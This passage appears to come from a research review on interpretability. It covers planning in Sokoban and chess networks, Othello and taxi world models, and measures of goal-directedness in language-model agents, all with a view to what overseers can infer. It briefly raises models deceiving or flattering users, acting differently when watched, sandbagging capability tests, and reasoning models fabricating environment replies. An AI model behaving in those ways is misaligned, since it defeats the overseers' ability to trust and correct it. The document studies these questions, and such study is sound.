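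The arrows changed as the agent computed. In one level, they first traced a short route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one that was open. In another, the agent changed which target it would push a box to. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra memory updates, the arrows predicted its later actions more accurately. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time around when the probes became accurate.

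To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to walk, and 200 more with a short and a long route for a box. They added the probe's vector for "never" at each square of the short route, and the vector for the direction of the long route at its start. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Edited layer | Walking route: probe vectors | Walking route: random vectors | Box route: probe vectors | Box route: random vectors |
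|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were about as large as the probe vectors, and their success rates varied widely between sets (the standard deviation was 38 percentage points for the walking route in the third layer). The box result in the first layer is therefore weak evidence, but the results in the third layer are hard to explain as the effect of disturbing the network in general.

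The evidence that the agent evaluates plans consists mostly of selected examples, so a sceptic could still say that it has many reflexes for common layouts and that the arrows merely forecast them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives the best answer to this objection, because it works out much of a similar network's procedure from its weights.

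That network's memory consists of 96 grids, which Taufeeque and colleagues call channels. They inspected all of them by hand and identified 59 as "path channels". In the simplest case, a high value at a square in one of these channels means that a box on that square will move in a particular direction, such as right or up. When they erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the path channels' larger effect is not only due to there being more of them.

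The weights between these channels extend a route one square at a time. If the "right" channel is active where a box stands, the weights activate it on the next square to the right, which is where the box would be after a push. Other weights extend routes backwards from the targets until they meet the routes coming from the boxes. Because these weights encode where each move leads, they hold part of a world model. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values, and the same weights pass these back along the route until it fades and another can replace it. Where two routes compete for a box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

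The researchers also used this account to predict that increasing the route-extending weights would keep longer routes stable. When they multiplied those weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards. An agent relying on memorised layouts would not be expected to do that. They found the same kinds of weights in four other networks that they had trained independently. Their work also shows that probes can pick up channels that are merely correlated with the agent's plan. For this reason, edits based on earlier probes changed the agent's next action as intended in only 20.7% of cases, compared with 53.2% when the researchers edited the agent-movement channels directly.

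Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent they studied is a learned optimiser in Hubinger's sense. Its internal standard differs slightly from the reward. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the path channels do not record the length of a route. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because that route's two ends meet sooner. The researchers could make it take the longer route by slowing down the shorter one.

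Whether this network is an optimiser depends on how general an optimiser must be. The network generates alternatives, rejects bad ones and settles on one that works, which is more than a reflex does. But its weights are specialised for getting boxes to targets, and all these edits changed the agent's route or next move but not its purpose. Wentworth's proposal to redirect a search would need the same machinery to be able to pursue a different goal, and nobody has shown that it can.

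### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an external search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network with the search switched off. The network has 109 million weights in 15 layers, and without search it still plays at a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Its developers trained it to match the results of searches by an earlier version, so search was part of its training, though nobody built search into the network.

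The researchers chose 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solves and a weaker network does not. In a typical puzzle, White gives up a knight, Black must capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with a rook. The researchers count each side's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, information about the third move should affect its choice of the first.

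The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board, so this can be tested. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues changed the position slightly so that the best move was different, then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. The effect was unusually large at the square where the third move would land. In layer 10, copying that square's activations lowered the log-odds of the correct move, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, lowered the log-odds by 0.55 on average.

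They also found a single connection that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, cut the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe read the third move's destination from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

The puzzles were chosen to require look-ahead, so these results do not show how often the network uses it. Jenner and colleagues also followed only the best line of play, whereas search involves considering more than one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined both deeper look-ahead and alternative lines. Cruz found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although his probes were much less accurate for the seventh. In 609 positions where two first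 moves were about equally good, disrupting the network's processing of the square of one line's third move often made the network more likely to start the other line. One would expect this if the network compares the lines by their later consequences.

But the opponent's replies had no significant direct effect when they landed on separate squares, although probes could find some information about them. The mechanisms also differed between types of position, and some responded mainly to checkmates. Cruz acknowledges that he cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The two may not be sharply distinct in a network with a fixed number of layers, which can only calculate a few moves ahead.

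The network sometimes calculates the right move but doesn't play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if the computation ended after each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at a middle layer but no longer did by the final layer. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", repeated the earlier tests on them, and found that the network still looked ahead. The third move's square again had an outsized effect, and probes read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

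The forgotten solutions were mostly sacrifices, and in 68.3% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play, because its later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect its own king and reduce the opponent's threats. When they shifted the activations to give the opponent's threats less weight, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. That supports their explanation but does not settle it, because the winning move in a puzzle is often a sacrifice, so bolder play should help anyway. On a general set of puzzles, the same edit also let the network solve 34.4% of those it had not solved at any layer.

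When the researchers ran the original training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave an average of 93.1% of its weight to the correct move, so the training objective did not cause the failure. Training on these positions would have taught the network to play the solution, but they probably never came up during training. Safe play is a good rule in ordinary games, and the network seems to have applied it to positions where it is wrong, much as the CoinRun agent kept running to the right.

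### Which parts of a goal these networks have

People associate having a goal with representing a target, searching for a way to reach it, and persisting when conditions change, but most of these networks do only some of these things. The CoinRun agent keeps moving right through a wall it had never been able to cross, but it apparently has no internal representation of the coin, and nobody has found a representation of anything else it is trying to reach. The maze network represents its target but often walks past it, and there is no good evidence that it searches for a route. Leela's network looks ahead and probably compares lines of play, but an unrelated preference can override the result. Only the Sokoban agents do all three. They represent the targets, search for routes to them, and form new plans when walls appear or disappear mid-level.

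An overseer who finds one of these features therefore can't assume the others. Predicting Leela's move from the look-ahead in its network would give the wrong answer in every forgotten puzzle. In CoinRun, if the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin, an overseer could conclude that the agent isn't pursuing it, but couldn't tell where the agent will go.

These results show that gradient descent can produce a network that plans internally, even if the network isn't given a planner. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Players who don't plan do badly at Sokoban, and Jenner and colleagues concede that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. The Sokoban agents' memory is also laid out like the board, which suits a method that extends routes from square to square. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a network of another design and in a small version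 of Pac-Man, but it is still unknown whether a generic agent learns to plan in a generic environment.

Language models are a harder case for the same methods. Researchers could find the game agents' plans because each square had its own set of activations and there were only a few possible moves. A language model's plan to deceive a user or finish software has no such layout, and its target may come from the prompt and change with the next one. Some of the chess result may still apply to language models. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which language models had the correct answer in their middle layers but gave a wrong one after seeing false examples or when flattering the user. The game agents receive no information about being trained or tested, so these experiments cannot show whether a system would pursue one goal when observed and another when not.

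## Experiments on reading world models from game-playing and predictive networks

The Sokoban and chess networks received the board as input. A network that receives only a list of moves has to infer the board from them, so it provides a better test of whether learning to predict data produces knowledge of the world that generated it.

Researchers who claim to have found such knowledge usually train a probe, compare it with a control, and then intervene to see whether the network behaves as if the world had changed. The control is often the same kind of probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. Even random weights preserve some information about the input, and a powerful probe can compute part of the answer itself, so only the improvement in accuracy over the control is evidence of what training added.

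### Othello from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, starting with Black. Each new disc must trap one or more opposing discs in a line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour several times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. They represented each move as one of 60 tokens and gave the model no rules or information about which squares were neighbours. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. To rule out memorisation, they trained another model without the games that began with one particular opening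 move, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be right about 53% of the time. A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, was right 79.6% of the time at best, only slightly better than the 73.3% it reached on a network with random weights. A non-linear probe, which is a tiny neural network, reached 98.3%. On the random network it reached only 74.6%, so the probe's extra power does not explain the improvement.

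For the intervention, Li and colleagues chose a square, such as one holding a white disc, and changed the activations in small steps until the probe reported a black disc there. Each step was

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x,

where x is the activations, α is a step size, and L measures how far the probe's answer is from the edited board. Editing one layer was not enough, because later layers drew on unedited information from earlier moves and partly reversed the change. The researchers therefore repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth onwards.

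For an edited board with N legal moves, they took the model's N most likely moves and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing from them. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors per position to 0.12. When they edited the activations to represent boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. A model that relied on memorized sequences would have had none that led to those positions.

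### Black and white, or mine and theirs

Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board in an essentially non-linear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same model in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* and found that a linear probe works almost perfectly if its labels are "mine", "theirs" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty".

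An opening illustrates the difference, with squares named by row letter and column number. After Black starts at C5, E5 holds a black disc and it is White's turn. White replies at C4, which turns the disc on D4 white but doesn't affect E5. It is now Black's turn. The disc on E5 is still black, but for the player about to move it has changed from "theirs" to "mine".

Suppose the network stores a number m for E5, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and another number t, which is +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. In this opening, the pair (m, t) is first (−1, −1) and then (+1, +1). In games where E5 holds a white disc, the pair is (+1, −1) or (−1, +1). A linear probe calculates wm + vt + b and answers "black" if the result is positive. To get both black cases right, it needs

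−w − v + b > 0 and w + v + b > 0,

and adding these gives b > 0. To get both white cases right, it needs

w − v + b < 0 and −w + v + b < 0,

and adding these gives b < 0. No linear probe can satisfy all four conditions. The colour is the product mt, which a non-linear probe can calculate, while a linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" only has to read m.

In the experiment, the linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with the relative labels and no more than 75.0% with the colours. The lower figure fits this explanation, because if 53% of squares are empty, a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that the relative labels work well with a linear probe, even in a model with one layer.

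Nanda and colleagues' random-network control is less convincing. It scored at most 37%, well below what always answering "empty" should achieve, so it probably understates how accurate a probe on an untrained network can be. Their other baseline, which picked the most common state of each square at each point in the game, scored 61.8%, and probes using the relative labels scored well above that.

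The interventions are stronger evidence. After finding the directions for "mine", "theirs" and "empty", Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc in the model's representation of the board by adding one vector to the activations at each layer. This gave 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Removing a disc gave 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73.

The model's internal representation of the board only partly explains how it picks moves. From about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than a fully correct board. When few empty squares are left, the model may use simpler rules, such as checking whether an empty square is surrounded. But editing the board representation late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, so the model seems to use more than one method at once.

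The Othello result has held up in other models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that the models learned very similar features of the board.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

All these probes looked for something the researchers could already describe. AlphaZero, a DeepMind chess system that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, plays better than any human, so researchers can also search it for concepts they can't yet describe. It learned entirely from games against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that many human chess concepts could nonetheless be predicted from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut,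 Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead looked for concepts that human players lack, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

They began with positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the system, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, AlphaZero's search supplied a preferred line of play and several worse ones. Schut and colleagues then looked for the vector v with the smallest Σ|vᵢ| such that

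v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻

at every step t, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred line and a worse one. The vector thus stands for something that the better plan has more of. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Making v sparse, with few non-zero entries, was meant to leave out irrelevant information.

Many vectors found in this way are useless or already familiar to chess players, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from AlphaZero's games did not describe the vectors consistently better than patterns from human games.

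As a control for this stage, other copies of the early version trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games and improved less. However, the copies trained on a concept also improved more than the controls on random positions. The selected positions may therefore be good teaching material in general, in addition to whatever they teach about one concept.

The grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved a set of puzzles, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

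| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant, but the result is fragile, because if each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about one time in eighteen.

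There was no control group, since all four players studied AlphaZero's solutions, and each was compared only with themselves. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers split the puzzles at random. The players may also have just learned to look for strange moves, and Schut and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the gain. They suggest that the effect is weaker in players this strong, who look for ideas that aren't obvious anyway. A control group that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions would have tested for this effect, as the control did for the early versions of AlphaZero.

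One puzzle shows what the players may have learned. A grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero would first move it to g5, provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreat to e3. This takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn weakens Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Without that weakness, White would be losing. One player went from zero to two correct answers out of four on the concept this puzzle illustrates.

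As a test of Olah's microscope, this result is encouraging but limited. The concepts came from inside the network, and the best players in the world seem to have benefited from them. But the players learned from examples of AlphaZero's play, as chess players have always learned from strong opponents, and the activations only helped select the examples. Schut and colleagues could describe the concepts only loosely. An overseer deciding whether to allow an action usually needs a statement about its consequences, which is harder to get than a better sense of which moves are good. Chess is also an easier case, because strong engines can check whether a surprising move works.

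Familiar concepts may be harder to find in the deeper layers of a network, which matter most. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a model that plays at grandmaster level. They identified human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations, much as Olah predicted for networks beyond human ability. The Othello probes are a reason for caution, though, because a familiar concept can also look absent when researchers describe it in the wrong terms.

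### The taxi model's map of Manhattan

Othello-GPT made very few illegal moves, which was consistent with its readable representation of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes models that also performed well but seemed to represent their world very inaccurately. Vafa and colleagues trained language models on taxi journeys through Manhattan to predict the next turn from the starting point, the destination and the turns so far. The most accurate model, trained on random walks, predicted a legal turn 99% of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from the routes it generated, the map bore little resemblance to Manhattan.

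Vafa and colleagues also devised tests that need no access to the activations. One compares two routes of the same length that have reached the same intersection and are headed for the same destination. A model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both, but these models often didn't. In another test, the researchers kept forcing the taxi off its chosen route, and performance fell sharply.

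In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of a model trained on random walks and came to a different conclusion. For 99.6% of the intersections in their test data, they could detect the taxi's presence from the activations at least 90% of the time. They then edited the taxi's position in the activations when it was one move from its destination, substituting an intersection that required a different move. The model chose the right move for the new position in 93.0% of 200 cases, compared with 8.0% when they used the vectors of random intersections and 0% without an edit.

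They also tested the streets by inserting the vector for an intersection and giving the model a move. For 76.6% of streets, the vector for the correct next intersection grew the most. This test comes closer to reading a world model than a probe for the current Othello board does, because it concerns what an action leads to.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the model's good map and the bad one it produces to interference. The model represents 4,516 intersections mostly within a small part of a 1,600-dimensional activation space, so their vectors overlap. Training journeys usually began about 9 moves from the destination, but the test journeys began about 32 moves away. On long journeys, the signal for the correct intersection can become weaker than the signals for others. The model then acts as though the taxi were elsewhere and may turn into a street that does not exist.

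If this is right, strengthening the correct signal should help. Adding the vector for the true intersection after every move reduced the share of journeys with an illegal turn from 8.5% to 2.7%. It also raised the success rate on forced detours, but only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so a weak position signal is probably not the only problem. In the test with two routes, Beckmann and colleagues could read the correct shared intersection from both routes in all 146 pairs they examined, including the 94 that later failed in the continuations.

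This defence does not extend to the models trained on more direct routes. For a model trained on the shortest routes, probes reliably identified only 12.7% of intersections, and the model almost never completed a forced detour. For a model trained on slightly varied shortest routes, probes identified no more than 17.1% of intersections, even though it was as large as the random-walk model. Shortest routes rarely show what happens after a wrong turn, which probably explains these results. For these models, the internal evidence supports Vafa and colleagues' original conclusion.

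However, the map reconstructed from the random-walk model's behaviour was misleading. This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues' theorem about extracting a world model from an agent's choices, because the theorem assumes that the agent stays competent at the goals used to test it.

### Orbits without Newton

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to Vafa's earlier work, examines whether a model that predicts well has learned the laws behind its data. Kepler described the paths of the planets, and Newton later explained them with a force that also applies to falling apples. A model trained on orbits might predict a planet's next position from the shape of its path, without having learned anything equivalent to Newton's force.

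The researchers give a trained model a small amount of data on a new task and examine how it extrapolates. They call this an inductive bias probe, although it is not a probe of activations in the usual sense. For the orbit model, the new task involves the forces on the planets. Under Newton's law,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

doubling the distance r between two bodies reduces the force to a quarter. A model that had organised its knowledge of orbits around this law should need few examples before extending it to other planets. The orbit model did not extrapolate in this way, despite being good at predicting orbits.

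The test has practical value, since models that did better on it also did better when the researchers trained them for new tasks that depended on the same world. But it measures what a model learns easily with further training, not what its activations contain. A model could represent the quantities needed to calculate a force and still fail to learn how to combine them from a few examples.

Vafa and colleagues also applied the test to models trained on Othello. These tended to treat positions as similar if they allowed the same legal moves, even if the boards differed. This could mean the models learn only which moves are legal and ignore the rest of the board, but the taxi model suggests a less damaging explanation. Beckmann and colleagues found that its vectors for intersections with the same legal turns were similar but distinct enough to identify nearly every intersection. The similarity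 made the taxi model more robust, because when it confused two such intersections, the turn it chose was often still legal.

### What an overseer can conclude from a successful probe

Predictive training can produce more than surface correlations, given the evidence that Othello-GPT and the random-walk taxi model learned representations of their worlds and use them.

High average accuracy does not justify trusting every reading. A probe that is right about 99.6% of Othello squares would get all 64 right on only about 77% of boards if its errors were independent (0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 0.77). Average accuracy is even less reassuring if a planner searches for actions that score well on the probe, as in the diamond vault.

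A correct reading may also fail to predict what the system does. In about a quarter of the taxi model's illegal turns, the true intersection was still the most active. A probe would have located the taxi correctly, but weaker signals from other intersections caused the model to make a turn that didn't exist.

A failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks the information being probed for. In 2022, an overseer with only a linear probe for black and white pieces would have wrongly concluded that Othello-GPT had no good representation of the board. The model did represent the board, but in terms of the current player's pieces and the opponent's. Those terms are obvious in hindsight because Othello is symmetrical, but overseers can't count on guessing the right terms for a system that reasons about biology or finance.

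The labels in these experiments were also unusually reliable. A short program can work out every Othello board from the moves, and a street map is enough to determine where a taxi is. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a probe trained on human judgments would act as a direct translator or a human simulator.

Reading a system's world model also reveals little about what the system will use it for. Li and colleagues trained a second Othello-GPT on championship games, and their non-linear probe could read its board with about 90% accuracy too. The first model had learned to make any legal move, and the second to imitate players who were trying to win. The researchers saw this difference only when they changed one square at a time and watched the predictions. The first model's predictions depended almost entirely on the squares that made the move legal, while the second's depended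 on many others as well.

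## Measurements of goal-directedness in language-model agents

A language model connected to tools can take actions, whereas Othello-GPT can only continue a game. The model usually gets its goal from a written instruction, so researchers know what it is supposed to aim at and can measure how strongly it pursues that aim. Two formal measures do this in different ways and can give conflicting results for the same behaviour.

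### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it does. In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves towards it 80% of the time.

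To score the mouse, they need a prediction of what a cheese-seeker would do. They give getting the cheese a utility U of 1 and missing it −1, and otherwise assume that behaviour is as random as possible. The predicted probability of moving in direction d when the cheese is at s is then

π_β(d | s) = exp(βU(d, s)) / Σ exp(βU(d′, s)),

where the sum runs over the possible directions d′. The number β sets how reliably the mouse picks the better direction. At β = 0 it moves at random, and at very large β it always goes to the cheese. The measure uses whichever β predicts the real mouse best, and compares that prediction with random guessing among the n available actions:

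score = max over β of E[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)].

The best β here is log 2, which predicts the right direction 80% of the time. The average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because a negative β predicts its moves perfectly.

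If observers don't know the goal, they can search a family of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour, but the score depends heavily on the family they choose. If utility may depend on the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, just as Shah's twitching robot maximises a utility function. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over outcomes. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little. If observers leave out the outcome that the system actually steers towards, the score will be misleadingly low.

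One of their theorems makes the measure more practical. If an agent can affect next week only through tomorrow's state, it must score at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. So an observer doesn't have to wait a week for evidence of goal-directedness.

In tests on a small grid with a cliff and gusts of wind, the score fell towards zero as the agent's moves became more random. It also fell when the target area was enlarged, because more kinds of behaviour then reach the target, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. But the score covers only the situations sampled. In the training levels of CoinRun, for example, the hypothesis that the agent wanted the coin would have predicted its moves well. This is one case of the limits that Bellot and colleagues proved on predicting agents from their behaviour.

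### How much of its ability an agent uses

A score of 0.19 could mean that the mouse has a poor sense of smell, or that it smells perfectly well and doesn't care much about cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what an agent achieves with what it could achieve:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀).

R is the agent's average reward, R₀ is the average from acting at random, and R_c is the average the agent would get if it used its abilities fully. The mouse averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and random movement averages 0. If the mouse's nose is right 80% of the time and the mouse always follows it, R_c is also 0.6 and GD is 1. If its nose is always right, R_c is 1 and GD is 0.6. MacDermott's measure gives 0.19 in both cases.

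For language models, the hard part is estimating R_c. Everitt and colleagues used a text-based world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error of about 10%. In one task, it must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. In a separate test, it estimates the height of one block. The researchers used the errors from that test to simulate the towers the model would build if it measured as carefully in the tower task. Suppose that random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 16.8 cm and the model's actual towers average 15.9 cm. Then GD is 0.9/1.8 = 0.5.

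Another task gives the model the blocks' heights and asks it to divide them into two towers as equal in height as possible. A third also has the model build the towers, with a 20% chance that any action turns into a random one and a 20% chance that a passage from Wikipedia interrupts the task. The last task combines all of this with measuring the blocks. The eight models came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

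Most of the models did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the margins of error are too wide to tell whether they fell short. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights to build a tower than when it only had to estimate a height, and the longer conversation did not explain the difference. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without measuring again.

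The models ranked in much the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar when the researchers measured how persistently each model rebuilt a tower that kept collapsing. This suggests that goal-directedness in this sense is a property of the model and not just of the task. It also differs from skill. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but no better than the others when they had to work out the arrangement first. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

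A low score may have causes other than a lack of effort. Developers may also train models to keep their outputs short, and a model that trades accuracy for brevity would stop measuring early. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that they measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt. The score does not measure whether training has given the model other goals, or whether it would take unauthorized actions. A model that deliberately did badly in the separate tests would lower R_c, and would then look more goal-directed than it was. The study also left out the reasoning models of early 2025, because they often made up the environment's replies, so its results may not apply to current agents.

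### A language model in a grid

Neither measure uses the agent's internal activity, so neither can distinguish an agent that isn't trying from one that has misread its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases by measuring goals and knowledge together. Their agent is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. It receives a square grid as text, with one symbol per square, reasons briefly, and moves one step up, down, left or right towards a marked goal. The grids have 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares a side, and range from open floors to mazes without loops. The researchers made ten grids for each combination of size and wall density, and ran the agent ten times on each grid.

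A standard search algorithm finds the best moves, so each of the agent's moves can be marked right or wrong. The agent made the right move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It was always right on open floors, but only 66.6% of the time in full mazes. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start with the goal made no significant difference. The agent's success didn't depend on where the goal was, whereas the maze network failed this test when the cheese was moved away from the top right.

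The agent behaved less consistently in grids with keys. When a locked door blocked the route, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still collected it in 17% of runs. It made few wrong moves in these grids, but 75% of those were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, it took the one with the key 67.3% of the time.

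Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned from games to associate keys with progress. A simpler possibility is that the agent gave too much weight to the instructions for these grids, which described how keys and doors work and stressed that it must pick up the key before it can open the door. This would lead to the same detours even if the model had not learned such an association in training.

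To find out what the agent knew, the researchers trained probes on its activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. Each probe received the activations and a square's coordinates and classified the square as agent, goal, wall or open floor. A small non-linear network was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% on the 11×11 grids, where a linear probe was right only 39.1% of the time.

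They conclude that the model stores its map non-linearly, but the comparison doesn't establish this. A linear probe adds one score based on the activations to another based on the coordinates, so a change in the activations raises or lowers the score for "goal" by the same amount on every square. The probe therefore cannot place the goal at the top left in one grid and the bottom right in another, even if the model stores the goal's position linearly.

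The 70% figure also needs a baseline. The outer squares are always walls, so on an 11×11 grid a probe could classify 40 of the 121 squares correctly from their coordinates alone. The study has no random-weights control like the one in the Othello experiments. The results for the agent and the goal are better evidence, because their positions change from grid to grid. The probe tended to mark several neighbouring squares as the goal, but its single best guess was less than two steps from the true position on average, even on the largest grids.

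Reasoning changed what the probes could read. Overall accuracy for the map fell from 75% before the agent reasoned to 60% afterwards. A second kind of probe tried to predict the agent's next ten moves. Its accuracy on the first move rose from 41.5% before reasoning to 66.5% after, compared with 25% for guessing. Its accuracy on the first five moves together was higher before reasoning, at 7.3%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Guessing is easy to beat, because routes often continue in a straight line and a probe that had learned only the general direction of the goal would also do better. Still, an overseer would apparently learn more about where such an agent thinks it is from its activations before reasoning, and more about its next move from those after it.

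The interventions gave little evidence that the agent uses this map. On 7×7 grids, the researchers replaced activations with those from a version of the grid where the agent or the goal had moved, so that a different move was right. Replacing them in one layer never changed the agent's move in 456 runs. Replacing them in all layers at once did, but only when done at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the answer. The effect at the grid tokens is unsurprising, since overwriting every layer there is almost the same as giving the model the other grid. The failure in single layers doesn't rule out that the agent uses the map, since editing one layer wasn't enough in Othello-GPT either.

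### How many mistakes the decoded map explains

Arghal and colleagues claim that many of the agent's mistakes are sensible given what it believes. For each step, they took the map decoded by the probe, placed the agent and the goal on their most probable squares, and worked out the best moves. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. They attribute a substantial share of the failures to an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

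A map that knew nothing would also excuse many wrong moves, and the paper doesn't report how many. A rough calculation is possible. Suppose a map of an open floor puts the agent and the goal on random squares. If they differ in both row and column, two of the four moves are right, and if they share a row or a column, only one is. The largest grids have 13×13 squares inside the outer wall, where two random squares share a row or column one time in seven. Any given move is then right with probability

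(6/7 × 2 + 1/7 × 1) / 4 ≈ 0.46.

In a maze without loops, only one move is right, so the figure is about 0.25. Between a quarter and nearly half of the wrong moves would therefore be right by chance according to a meaningless map. The reported rates are higher than chance, at 88.4% in grids with few walls and 37.4% in full mazes, so the decoded map probably contains information about the mistakes. But the average of 58% is only about 12 to 33 percentage points above chance, and the rate is lowest in full mazes, where the agent makes wrong moves most often.

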